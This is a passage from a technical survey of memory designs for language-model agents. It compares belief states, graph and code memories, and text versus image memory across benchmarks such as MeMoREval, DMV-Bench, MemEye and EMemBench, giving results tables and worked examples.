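Assigning proper probabilities requires a list of everything that could be true. For ALFWorld, the researchers took the possible locations from the game's rules and wrote the update procedure by hand. No such list exists for the reasons an online service might time out.

### A belief in words

A language model can instead describe its belief in ordinary text, which needs no fixed list. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a new belief from its previous belief, its last action and the result. Bayes' rule uses the same inputs, but here the language model does the updating. A second call then chooses an action using the instructions and the new belief, without the earlier history.

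The researchers tried this on five tasks, including word games and customer service, with three models that had not been trained for it. When the models used beliefs instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The beliefs were usually much shorter than the histories, but they left out facts or contained errors, and later updates carried these mistakes forward.

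One error occurred in a game of Mastermind, in which the player must find a secret four-digit code. The code was 4518, and DeepSeek R1's belief correctly listed 12 possible codes. The model guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other digit was not in the code. Three of the 12 codes fit this answer: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But while updating its belief, the model recalled feedback it had never received and concluded that the last digit must be 7. Its new belief listed only 4527 and 4537, which left out the correct code.

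The true code was no longer on the list, and the model would have only this faulty belief to work from at the next update. With the full history, it could have gone back to the feedback and rebuilt the list. A single mistake can therefore remove the truth from a text belief, even one that represents uncertainty well. In Lidayan and colleagues' tests, models often recovered when later feedback contradicted the belief, but by then they had wasted turns.

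Training can reduce such mistakes. In Combination Lock, a similar game with three-character codes, the researchers calculated which characters were still possible at each position and rewarded the model when its belief matched. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on codes made of digits and tested it on codes made of letters:

| Trained agent | Wrong guesses per game | Peak length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
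| Text belief, rewarded only for game results | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Text belief, also rewarded for accuracy | 9.0 | 800 |

The last agent did slightly better than the one with the full history and used less than half as many tokens. But this kind of grading needs an exact answer to check the belief against. In a programming task without one, the researchers rewarded beliefs that helped the model reconstruct the user's last message. The share of software tests passed rose only from 45.5% to 47.9%, still below the 51.9% reached by the agent with the full history.

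*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "belief state", for a record of the task, the current stage of progress, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. This record contains no probabilities. The model learns from successful trajectories which observations to save and when a stage is complete.

On eight environments from the AgentGym benchmark, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system trained on the same trajectories. Much of the improvement probably comes from the training method. In a separate ALFWorld test with a small model, removing or replacing unhelpful actions in the training examples raised success from 48.5% to 84.5%, while the model still read the full history. Switching to the PABU record raised success to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read.

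PABU lists attempted actions so that the agent does not repeat them. This works well in a game where a failed action will fail again. But the agent needs to retry the service that timed out, and a list like this could discourage it from doing so.

### Graphs and programs

A memory can also mark what the agent has not yet explored, without estimating any probabilities. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) does this in a graph of a text world. A model turns each observation into facts with three parts, such as "mug, in, cabinet 3". It compares these with stored facts about the same objects, deletes stored facts that are outdated and adds the new ones. Some facts record gaps in the agent's knowledge, such as "kitchen, has an unexplored exit, south". A program can use these to list the exits the agent has not tried.

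AriGraph also keeps the full text of every observation, linked to the facts that came from it, so the original text is still available if the model deletes a fact by mistake. To find useful observations, it first retrieves relevant facts and then scores each observation by (n/N) · log₂ N, where N is the number of facts from that observation and n is the number retrieved. An observation with eight facts, four of them retrieved, scores 1.5. One with two facts, both retrieved, scores 1, and one with a single fact scores 0 because its text probably adds nothing.

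In text games played with GPT-4, the agent found a hidden treasure in a world of 36 rooms. Agents that used the full history, summaries or similarity search failed even with 12 rooms. These results include only the best three of five attempts for each agent. In a game about returning misplaced objects, old observations were less useful because an object's earlier location could mislead the agent.

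The researchers also used NetHack, a dungeon game, to test how far the graph could make up for a restricted view. The agent averaged 342 points when it saw only its current room, 593 when it also had the graph, and 675 when it saw everything explored so far on the current level. Each average comes from only three runs, and scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

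AriGraph and the system in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) both store each current fact as simply true. The latter records facts as Python code. One part of the code describes types of object, such as the rule that a closed container must be opened before its contents are accessible. Another part describes procedures that use those objects. After each episode, a model proposes changes, and the program accepts them only if every stored procedure still runs.

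With GPT-4.1-mini, this system had the best average rank across three benchmarks, but its leads were small. It solved about two more of the 149 ScienceWorld tasks than Agent Workflow Memory did, and three more of the 117 tasks in PlanCraft, a crafting game, than Reflexion did. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 41.7% of tasks, far below ExpeL's 60.1%.

Running the procedures catches harmful changes. Without this check, success on PlanCraft fell from 49.6% to 39.3%. But code that records something false can still run without errors. A line that sets the service's status to "broken" would pass even if the service were working, so the check is better suited to stable rules, such as crafting recipes, than to ambiguous events.

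### Learning to overwrite

Keeping old alternatives is a mistake when a fact has clearly changed. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained agents can discard outdated information. The agents' memory was part of the trained network, not an external store, and they were not language models.

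In the first task, Endless T-Maze, the agent walks down a series of corridors. At the start of each, it sees a cue for whether to turn left or right at the end. Only the latest cue matters, so a single corridor tests whether the agent can retain a cue, and several corridors test whether it can also replace an old cue with a new one. The table shows success rates when corridor lengths varied randomly from 1 to 10.

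| Type of memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory, whose traces fade over time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Hadamard Memory, a matrix memory | 91% | 6% | 0% |
| GTrXL, a transformer | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| None | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the agents retained one cue almost perfectly but failed when they had to replace it. Fast and Forgetful Memory did much better when all corridors had the same length, solving 73% of the mazes with ten corridors of length 10. Gradual fading may work when the timing is predictable, whereas an LSTM's "forget gate" learns when to discard old information. In further tests, a recurrent network without gates adapted to fewer new maze settings than the LSTM, which supports this explanation.

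The LSTM's advantage did not carry over to the second task, Color-Cubes. The agent has to reach a cube of a given colour on a grid while the other cubes sometimes jump to new positions. With three cubes and three targets in a row, every agent scored zero, even when it saw the colours again after each jump. On the simplest version, which has a single cube and requires no overwriting, the LSTM scored only 52%, while the other three types of memory scored 100%.

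In the hardest version, the agent sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours, so it has to work out which cube moved. If cubes are still where red and green were, the cube in the new place must be blue. With an explicit store of each cube's colour and last position, the agent would only have to compare two short lists. But it would have to update the store after every jump, and these experiments did not test whether a language model would do so reliably.

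## What is lost when visual experience is stored as text?

A list of colours and positions would be enough for the Color-Cubes task because its designers know that nothing else matters. An agent in a house can't know in advance which details will matter. It might write "several mugs on the counter", and a user might later ask for the orange one. In *MEIA*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) argued that purely textual memory loses a great deal of detail, and gave their simulated café robot a floor-plan image alongside its list of objects and coordinates.

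### What a description can hold

Let X be an image, D a description that a model writes from it, and Y the answer to a later question. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much the image reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about the answer. The model writes D from X alone, so D can tell a reader about Y only what X already contained. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, puts this as:

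I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; X)

The two sides are equal only if the description keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the answer. The describer may add general knowledge, such as that mugs are usually ceramic, but a viewer of the image can have the same knowledge.

The inequality would also hold if the describer knew the question, but then a few words could be enough to make the two sides equal. Suppose a photograph shows six mugs, each independently given one of eight equally likely colours. If the describer knows that the user will ask about the fourth mug's colour, it can write down that colour and lose nothing needed for the answer. If the user is equally likely to ask about any mug and the description has room for two colours, it contains the answer a third of the time. Otherwise the reader has to guess, so it is right in 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/8) = 5/12 of cases, or 42%. An ideal reader of the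 photograph is always right. A longer description could list all six colours, but the next question might be about something else it leaves out, such as a chipped handle.

A missing detail can also prevent the agent from finding the entry. In an example from *RAVEN* (2026), a paper on robot memory, a caption describes a picture of chicken thighs only as "meat in a refrigerator". A later search for "chicken thighs" may miss the entry.

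### Why a model may still do better with text

The inequality limits what an ideal reader could recover, but it does not show that a real model can use the image. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) tested this on questions from WorldMemArena, the benchmark that scores four stages of memory, keeping only questions for which the stored evidence was sufficient. GPT-5-mini answered 70.2% correctly when given the right evidence with the original images, and 91.6% when the dataset's reference captions replaced the images.

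The model could get more out of the captions than the images, even though the captions did not contain more information. The selection of questions also favoured captions, because another model judged whether the evidence was sufficient by reading the reference captions. A question stayed in the test only if those captions appeared to contain the answer.

Captions that a model writes without knowing the question are a different matter. The next test used a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and evidence retrieved by a memory system called AUGUSTUS:

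| Form of the visual evidence | Evidence still sufficient | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | – | 53.9% |
| Reference captions | 100% | 75.6% |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.3% | 48.6% |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 46.9% |
| Images and captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | – | 52.1% |

Lost information is enough to explain why the generated captions did worse than the reference captions. If the model answered 75.6% of the questions whose answers survived in the captions and none of the others, it would score 51% with Qwen's captions and 46% with GPT-4o-mini's, close to the measured figures. The captions lost at least a third of the answers in the images, but accuracy was only 5 to 7 points lower than with the images themselves. The model seems to have made up for much of the loss because the text was easier for it to read than the images.

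Misreading images explains only some of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues also asked the model simple questions about each fact it needed. In about 21% of cases, it failed both the original question and at least one of the simple ones. In another 29% to 32%, it answered all the simple questions correctly but still got the final answer wrong. Training the 8-billion-parameter version to read the facts and reason from them raised its score on the benchmark's test questions from 62.4% to 74.2% when it had the right evidence. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the model reading the memory and not from the form of the memory.

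Keeping an image next to a note may not protect the agent from an error in the note. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), researchers inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning and supplied the correct evidence either as an image or as equivalent text. On one set of scenes, nine of ten models corrected the statement more often when given text, by 35.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-9B corrected it 95% of the time with text and 40% with images. The false statements were in the model's own reasoning rather than a memory store, so the effect may be smaller for errors in stored notes.

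### Experience first, requests later

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MeMoREval, a benchmark for testing whether stored images help an agent. It has 53 tasks set in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic, each with seven to nine rooms and 200 to 300 objects.

Every task has two phases. In the first, a robot follows a script in which it tours the rooms and then sees an event, such as a person claiming a mug or an object going into a cabinet. The memory system records this without access to the later requests. In the second phase, the agent starts with an empty context window and receives requests for information, such as which room the satchel is in, or for an action, such as fetching it. For an action, the agent submits a complete plan, which the robot carries out without returning new observations, so the agent can't make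 up for a poor memory by opening cabinets until it finds the mug. It succeeds at a task only if it handles every request correctly.

The researchers compared six forms of memory:

- **Text** contains user messages, the results of actions, and lists of the objects in view, including whether they are open and what they rest on or in.
- **Text and descriptions** adds a model's description of each camera frame, with a limit of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. These are three separate conditions.
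- **Text and frames** adds the camera frames themselves, with a box and a number on each object.
- **Text, frames and scene graphs** also adds structured lists of object positions and relations.

They tested each form with five memory backends, including A-MEM and Mem0, and ran every combination three times. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Writing costs are per 1,000 steps of experience, and reading costs are per successful request.

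| Memory | Tasks completed | Information requests | Action requests | Writing cost | Reading cost, information | Reading cost, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 17% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Text | 39% | 53% | 51% | $9.30 | $0.031 | $0.055 |
| Descriptions, 64 tokens | 56% | 70% | 64% | $11.08 | $0.038 | $0.062 |
| Descriptions, 256 tokens | 59% | 73% | 68% | $11.76 | $0.032 | $0.054 |
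| Descriptions, 1,024 tokens | 60% | 73% | 71% | $12.09 | $0.030 | $0.051 |
| Frames | 70% | 82% | 77% | $9.30 | $0.026 | $0.047 |
| Frames and scene graphs | 75% | 85% | 82% | $9.30 | $0.028 | $0.049 |
| Facts written by hand | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |

The first and last rows come from a single run each. Without memory, the agent solved 3 of the 53 tasks. With facts the researchers wrote for each task, it solved all 53. Text can therefore hold everything these tasks require, provided the writer knows what will matter.

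The 39% for text alone is a poor measure of how well text can work, because the text records omitted colour and texture by design. Comparing descriptions with frames is fairer, since the model wrote the descriptions from the same frames and could mention colours. Frames did better than descriptions by about nine percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.5).

Raising the limit on descriptions from 64 to 1,024 tokens gained only four points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that length alone does not solve the problem. But judging by the writing costs, the model produced only about 270 more tokens per frame under the highest limit than under the lowest, so most descriptions probably stopped far short of 1,024. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an exhaustive description would achieve.

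Frames were also cheaper to save than text descriptions because saving them requires no model call. The longest descriptions raised the cost of writing by 30%, since a model had to process every frame whether or not anyone later asked about it. These figures exclude the cost of disk space. With text alone, the agent made the fewest tool calls per request but produced the most reasoning (4,200 tokens, compared with 3,100 for frames), perhaps because it was trying to work out facts missing from its memory.

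### Which information needs an image?

The benefit depended on what the agent had to remember:

| What the agent had to remember | Tasks | Longest descriptions | Frames | Frames and scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object had a certain colour or pattern | 10 | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| How objects were arranged | 11 | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Where an object was | 11 | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| Counts and collections across rooms | 8 | 58% | 61% | 60% |
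| A user's preference | 5 | 63% | 63% | 71% |
| What was behind a door or under a lid | 4 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Which way of doing an action had worked | 4 | 53% | 57% | 73% |

Frames clearly outperformed descriptions for appearance and object location. In the other rows, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and some rows contain only four or five tasks. Adding scene graphs clearly helped with arrangements and user preferences, but they contain no colours and did not help with appearance.

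For agents that operate a computer screen, whether image or text memory works better also depends on the situation. In *Memory Modality Selection for GUI Agents*, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a program, SwitchMem, to choose between the two at each step. It chose images more often on visually dense screens and after the first step, and it did better on three benchmarks than always using one form.

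The best form also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues tested three models once each on all the tasks with three backends. Each model wrote its own memory entries and descriptions.

| Model | Text | Longest descriptions | Frames | Frames and scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40% | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 36% | 39% | 55% | 57% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 33% | 45% | 41% | 50% |

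GLM 5.3 Flash did four points worse with frames than with long descriptions. That is about six of 159 attempts, too few to show that descriptions are better for this model, but it showed no sign of the gain from frames that the other two models had. GPT 5.6 Sol benefited greatly from frames and almost not at all from its own descriptions. All three models did best with frames and scene graphs together.

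The simulator supplied the object labels, boxes and positions from its own record of what the robot had observed, so they were more accurate than a real robot's would be. Two demonstrations on a physical robot also succeeded. In one, the robot threw away a soda can and later fetched the fruit that had been next to it. People had labelled the objects in its map.

### Choosing which images to keep

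A robot that saves every frame eventually runs out of space. In another test, the memory writer decided which frames to keep, using only the text observations. It faced the same difficulty as a writer of descriptions, because it had to choose before it knew the request. These results cover 41 of the tasks:

| Backend | Text only | Every frame | Frames the writer chose | Share of frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
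| Wiki, a set of named pages | 38% | 63% | 46% | 8% |
| A-MEM | 36% | 72% | 62% | 55% |
| Mem0 | 36% | 66% | 58% | 25% |
| ObsMem | 36% | 67% | 63% | 49% |

Success fell with every backend. A-MEM's writer kept more than twice the share of frames that Mem0's did, but success fell slightly more with A-MEM, so the number of frames was not the only factor. No test used randomly chosen frames, so it's unclear whether the writers chose better than chance.

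Showing the writer the images did not solve the problem either. When the system saved every frame and also showed the frames to the writer, success stayed the same with the ObsMem backend and fell by three to nine points with the other three.

Saved frames are also useless if the agent cannot find them. The researchers joined the experience from 10 or 11 tasks into one long history and then made all the requests:

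| Backend | Separate tasks, descriptions | Separate tasks, frames | Long history, descriptions | Long history, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 44% | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| A-MEM | 61% | 72% | 56% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 51% | 66% | 56% | 67% |
| ObsMem | 56% | 67% | 44% | 45% |
| Transcript of all observations | 65% | 68% | 23% | 28% |

The agent could read at most 20,000 characters of text memory at a time, so it could no longer see the transcript's older lines, which contained the step numbers it needed to request the matching frames. Frames still outperformed the longest descriptions by a large margin with A-MEM and Mem0, but by only one or two points with the wiki and ObsMem.

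### Details that nobody asked the agent to notice

MeMoREval left colour out of its text records but allowed descriptions to mention it. *DMV-Bench* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the important detail is irrelevant to the agent's task when the agent sees it.

The agent browses a simulated furniture shop with 1,000 products. Each product photograph contains a small extra object in a particular colour, such as a red baseball cap on a chair, and no two products share the same combination. The researchers searched all 13,140 of the shop's text fields and found no mention of these objects or colours.

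In each session, the agent compares products in one category for 22 to 28 steps. Its context window is then cleared. Later, a user asks to go back to the product with the red baseball cap, and the agent has to open the right page and add the product to a wish list. To make the comparison fair, the researchers recorded each model's browsing once and replayed the recording into every memory system.

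Their own system, DualMem, stores each product page as a photograph and a caption, with an embedding of each. When a request arrives, it compares the request with both embeddings. Like Generative Agents, it rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 before it combines them:

score = α · image score + (1 − α) · caption score

The main tests use α = 0.75, so the image score has a weight of 0.75 and the caption score 0.25. Suppose the chair with the cap has an image score of 0.9 but a caption score of only 0.2, because its caption omits the cap. A plain red chair has an image score of 0.5 and a caption score of 1. The chair with the cap then ranks first, with a combined score of 0.725 against 0.625. With equal weights, the red chair would rank first, with 0.75 against 0.55. The agent receives the photographs and captions of the five highest-scoring products.

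The table shows the share of requests that led to the right product after 5, 15 and 50 sessions. "Lite" marks the researchers' adaptations of published systems.

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5 | 15 | 50 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5 | 15 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Product type only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Captions | 58.9% | 50.5% | 47.7% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
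| WorldMM-lite | 43.5% | 38.2% | 37.0% | 37.3% | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| MMA-lite | 46.1% | 35.8% | 36.9% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 35.2% |
| M2A-lite | 65.7% | 61.9% | 64.7% | 69.0% | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| DualMem | 82.7% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 81.2% | 74.6% | 68.3% |

DualMem's lead over the runner-up, M2A-lite, was statistically significant with both Gemini and Qwen at 5, 10 and 15 sessions. At 50 sessions, the two systems were level when using Gemini. When using Qwen, DualMem led by 8.5 points, but that test had only five chains of sessions, too few for even a consistent lead to reach the usual threshold for significance.

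Storing images was not enough for good performance. WorldMM-lite has a visual memory but did worse than plain captions, while M2A-lite, which gives the agent text snippets, came second.

The captions did surprisingly well, given that only 16.5% of them named both the colour and the object. This may be partly because the objects hint at the type of furniture, as a bronze bookend suggests a bookshelf. The agent could also open a remembered product page and look at its photograph again, which it could not do in MeMoREval. The caption scores therefore overstate how much of the detail survived as text.

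The decline over sessions seems to come mostly from the growing number of stored products, not from the age of the memories. With Gemini, the agent viewed about 11 products per session, so the store grew from roughly 55 entries after 5 sessions to several hundred after 50. Within the 15-session chains, DualMem found 73.6% of the products from one session earlier and 70.3% of those from 14 sessions earlier.

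Further tests with Gemini on five-session chains varied what DualMem used to search its memory and what it then showed the agent. When the search weighted images and captions equally, the agent succeeded in 79.9% of cases if shown only images, 78.9% if shown both, and 72.0% if shown only captions. When the agent was shown both, it succeeded in 65.1% of cases if the search used only captions and 79.7% if it used only images. Images helped at both stages, but more in the search. The best result, 82.0%, came from α = 0.75, which suggests that captions still help to match a request made in words.

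Tang and colleagues chose this weight using Gemini's five-session results, which gives DualMem a slight advantage on those results. With equal weights, DualMem would still have scored well above M2A-lite. The test also covers only one kind of detail, which was deliberately kept out of the text, so it can't show how often an agent in ordinary use needs to remember such details.

### How fine does the detail have to be?

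Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEye*, sort visual details by how fine they are. Their benchmark has 371 questions about long conversations that include 438 images, such as photographs of a home renovation or screenshots of a card game. It has four levels:

- **Scene:** the overall setting, such as the sky behind a cartoon dinosaur.
- **Region:** one part of the picture, such as which cabinet sample is nearest to a brass fitting on the floor.
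- **Instance:** one particular object among similar ones, such as recognising the same cabinet sample in a later photograph.
- **Pixel:** small text, exact colours or textures, such as the number on a museum tag.

The researchers removed or revised questions that models could answer from very short captions, so the benchmark shows where captions fail but not how often. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct evidence for each question, either as the original images or as detailed captions written by GPT-5.2. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

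| Level | Questions | Captions | Images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 49 | 0.653 | 0.776 | +0.122 |
| Region | 42 | 0.262 | 0.524 | +0.262 |
| Instance | 144 | 0.358 | 0.622 | +0.264 |
| Pixel | 136 | 0.335 | 0.632 | +0.298 |

Captions were weaker at every level, with the largest change between the scene and its parts. From there on, the difference grew only slightly.

Images helped less when the model had to find the evidence in the full history. Across three memory designs, using images instead of captions raised the average score by 0.14 on instance-level questions but only 0.02 on pixel-level questions. One likely reason is that 118 of the 136 pixel-level questions also require the model to link several pieces of evidence or follow a change, whereas about half of the instance-level questions depend on a single piece of evidence.

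Better captions can recover much of what is missing. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write new captions two to three times as long, with a prompt that asked for small text, exact colours, identities and positions. They tested these with similarity search on 120 questions:

| Level | Images | Original captions | Longer, targeted captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and region | 0.590 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
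| Instance and pixel | 0.428 | 0.235 | 0.387 |
| Pixel only | 0.419 | 0.203 | 0.325 |

The new captions closed the gap for coarse details and most of the gap for fine ones, but did not close it at the pixel level. This fits the information argument. The captioning model did not know the questions, but its prompt specified what kind of detail they would involve, which an agent in a new house usually does not know. The new captions also differed in length and came from a different model, so the benefit of the targeted prompt alone is uncertain.

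Images can be a disadvantage when the scene changes. On 74 instance-level questions that depended on a single piece of evidence, similarity search scored 0.66 with images and 0.32 with captions. On ten instance-level questions about something that had changed, it scored 0.30 with images and 0.55 with captions. Ten questions is a very small sample, and images and captions scored nearly the same when these questions were multiple-choice. But the system's searches often returned pictures of the right subject from the wrong time. An old photograph of a mug in cabinet 1 looks as convincing as a new one of the mug in cabinet 3. When the researchers supplied only the evidence for the latest state, the model did almost as well as it did with all the correct evidence, so the main difficulty was identifying the current picture.

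## Does memory help as much in visual games as in text games?

In a game, an agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so two agents rarely have the same history to remember. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory under these conditions, using text adventures and a survival game that the agent sees as pictures. After an agent plays an episode of up to 200 steps, a program generates about 80 questions about that episode and computes the correct answers from the game's internal record. The same agent then answers the questions. As with other question tests, the scores don't show whether memory made the agents play better.

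### The games and the questions

The text games run on Jericho, a program that connects agents to classic text adventures. Li and colleagues used 15 of these games, including *Zork* and *Colossal Cave Adventure*. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "take lantern" and reads the result. The agent also received its score, the name of its location and a list of possible commands.

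Crafter is a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player walks around a 64-by-64-tile map, has to eat, drink and sleep, and makes tools from wood, stone and iron. At each step, the agent saw a small picture of the tiles around it, so most of the map was out of view. It also received a picture key to the game's objects and a line of text with its health, food, water and energy.

There are seven types of question:

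| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | One recorded fact | How many wooden swords did you have at step 120? |
| Multi-hop | Finding one moment by way of another | What did you do four steps before you first slept? |
| Induction | A pattern over many steps | What was your longest unbroken run of upward moves? |
| Spatial | Direction, distance or route | In which direction was the nearest lake at step 103? |
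| Temporal | Order or time between events | Did your food fall below 7 before you first collected wood? |
| Logical | A conclusion from the state of the game | What caused your death? |
| Adversarial | Noticing that something never happened | When did you first collect a diamond? (The agent never did.) |

### Results with and without A-MEM

The table compares the in-context baseline, which could read the whole episode, with A-MEM, the store of linked notes. The last two columns exclude the adversarial questions and average the other six question types with equal weight.

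| Game and model | All questions, in context | All questions, A-MEM | Six types, in context | Six types, A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| Text, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8% | 51.4% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Text, Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 51.9% | 42.7% | 46.1% |
| Crafter, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Crafter, Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.2% | 36.3% | 29.8% | 30.1% |
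| Crafter, InternVL3.5-38B | 32.0% | 34.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

Across all questions, A-MEM clearly helped the two open models in the text games and made little difference in Crafter. GPT-5.1's small loss in Crafter could be chance, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between maps and was averaged over only five maps.

In the text games, GPT-5.1 did as well with the raw log as with A-MEM, because A-MEM's gains and losses cancelled out. A-MEM lowered the model's score on single-hop questions from 76.7% to 51.4%, but raised it on spatial questions from 34.5% to 46.0% and on temporal ones from 54.1% to 62.7%. A strong model can often find a single fact in the log, whereas a search of the store may miss it. All the episodes were short enough to fit in the context window, so the result may not hold for longer games.

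Much of the benefit in the text games came from adversarial questions, where the correct reply is "not answerable". With A-MEM, Qwen2.5-32B's score on these rose from 49.1% to 88.7%. An agent can do well on these questions by declining to answer whenever its search finds nothing, but this can lower its score on questions that do have answers, as happened with Mem0. With GPT-5.1, Mem0 scored 92.1% on adversarial questions, compared with 46.9% for the raw log, but 8.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 35.7% for the raw log.

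Without the adversarial questions, A-MEM's gains in the text games fall to 5.3 and 3.4 points for the open models, and GPT-5.1 loses 1.7 points. In Crafter, the gains are between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The open models still benefit more in the text games, but the difference is much smaller than in the overall scores.

### What went wrong

Li and colleagues read through the agents' errors and found several recurring types:

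- **Missing the key moment.** A question asked what the agent did two steps after its reasoning first mentioned the word "out". That was at step 79, when it was looking for a way out of a maze, and at step 81 it went north. The agent didn't find step 79 and replied that the question was not answerable.
- **Undercounting.** An agent had visited 25 places. It listed 20 of them, then merged some that it took for duplicates and answered 18.
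- **Confusing adjacent things.** The agent was standing on grass next to a patch of sand, and answered that it was standing on sand.
- **Mistaking attempts for results.** The agent had collected wood five times. It counted every attempt to chop a tree and answered 20.

In another case, the agent correctly identified four consecutive moves to the left in its explanation, but answered three. Better memory would not have prevented this error.

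### Joining many small views into one map

Spatial questions in Crafter had some of the lowest scores. A-MEM raised the spatial scores of all three models, but the best result, from GPT-5.1 with A-MEM, was 24.3%. The other five results were between 6.1% and 17.6%.

One question asked how many different trees an agent had seen. The answer was 18, but the agent replied that it couldn't tell, because the same tree can leave the picture and come back. Adding up the trees in each picture would count some of them many times. To recognise a tree it has seen before, an agent has to work out where each one stands:

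position of tree = position of agent + position of tree relative to agent

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and sees a tree two tiles to the right and one tile up, at (2, 1). It walks three tiles right to (3, 0) and sees a tree one tile to the left and one up. This is also at (2, 1), so it is the same tree. But if the agent tried to move four times, a cow blocked one of the moves, and the agent counted attempts, it would place itself at (4, 0) and the tree at (3, 1). It would then count two trees, and every later position would be wrong by one tile.

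The program that computes the answers avoids this problem because it has the full map and the agent's true position. It combines all the areas the agent has seen, leaves out any trees the agent has cut down, and counts the rest.

Planning a route requires a map too, and the map has to include obstacles. One agent had to give the shortest route to the nearest lake, which was outside its current view. The correct answer was one step right, six up and three right, because a stone tile directly above the agent blocked the way. The agent answered four right and seven up. It remembered roughly where the lake was, but was one tile off and overlooked the stone.

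Shorter histories made Crafter easier for two of the three models. When the questions covered only the first 50 steps, GPT-5.1's overall score with the raw log rose from 43.8% to 48.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 35.2% to 47.1%, while InternVL's fell slightly. GPT-5.1's score on induction questions rose from 17.1% to 39.0%. In the text games, GPT-5.1's overall score hardly changed with shorter histories. These results fit the idea that combining many pictures is difficult in itself. However, A-MEM still did not improve GPT-5.1's overall score on the shorter Crafter histories.

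### The same history for every agent

Each agent answers questions about its own episode, so a memory system could score higher just because its episode was easier to remember. To control for this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play each text game once and gave all the GPT-5.1 agents the same log and questions. The in-context baseline scored higher on these shared logs than on its own episodes, while LangMem and A-MEM scored lower.

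The researchers conclude that stores are most useful when agents record their own experience. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1's games differed from the other agents' games in ways that made the questions easier or harder. The researchers did not run this comparison in Crafter, so it can't show whether the difference between text and visual games would remain with fixed histories.

The effect of memory on questions about time depends on the kind of history the agent must recall. Three memory systems raised scores on these questions by 17 to 35 points on LoCoMo's conversations, but the same systems lowered Qwen3-32B's scores by 7 to 14 points in the text games. An agent can often answer a question about a conversation by retrieving a dated fact, whereas in a game it may have to determine which of two events came first among 200 similar steps, and condensed notes can lose the order.

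This effect also depends on the model. A-MEM lowered Qwen3-32B's temporal score in the text games but raised those of GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-32B.

### People with and without the log

Eleven people played the text games and answered questions about their own episodes, first from memory and then with the log. Three of them did the same with Crafter, where they could also look at the saved pictures. They had 60 seconds per question.

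| | From memory | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Text games | 23.2% | 65.6% |
| Crafter | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Spatial questions in Crafter | 5.7% | 34.7% |

People remembered little of the detail needed to answer these questions, such as exactly what was in their inventory at step 120. With the log, they did better than any of the agents, so the agents have room to improve. The time limit explains some of people's remaining errors. With 180 seconds per question, they scored 71.6% on a sample of five text games.

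Even with the log and the pictures, people answered only about a third of the spatial questions in Crafter correctly, so the agents' low scores are partly due to the questions. The human results are only a rough guide, because there were three players and their episodes differed from the agents'.

### Does the visual setting explain the difference?

Jericho and Crafter differ in much more than the form of their observations. Locations have names in Jericho's text adventures but not in Crafter, where the player crosses open ground. The questions studied in the two also differ. A cleaner test would give the same game's observations to some agents as text and to others as pictures.

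In Crafter, the agents could also read a text log of their actions, their stated reasons for those actions, and their health and supplies, so they could answer some questions without looking at a picture. The researchers combined the saved pictures into large grids of small images, which may have made the pictures harder to read.

A-MEM was the only store tested in Crafter, because Mem0 and LangMem couldn't accept images. Its weak results there may reflect how it handles images, or the details that any text description leaves out. They don't rule out gains from a memory built for images.

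### What agents kept while playing Pokémon

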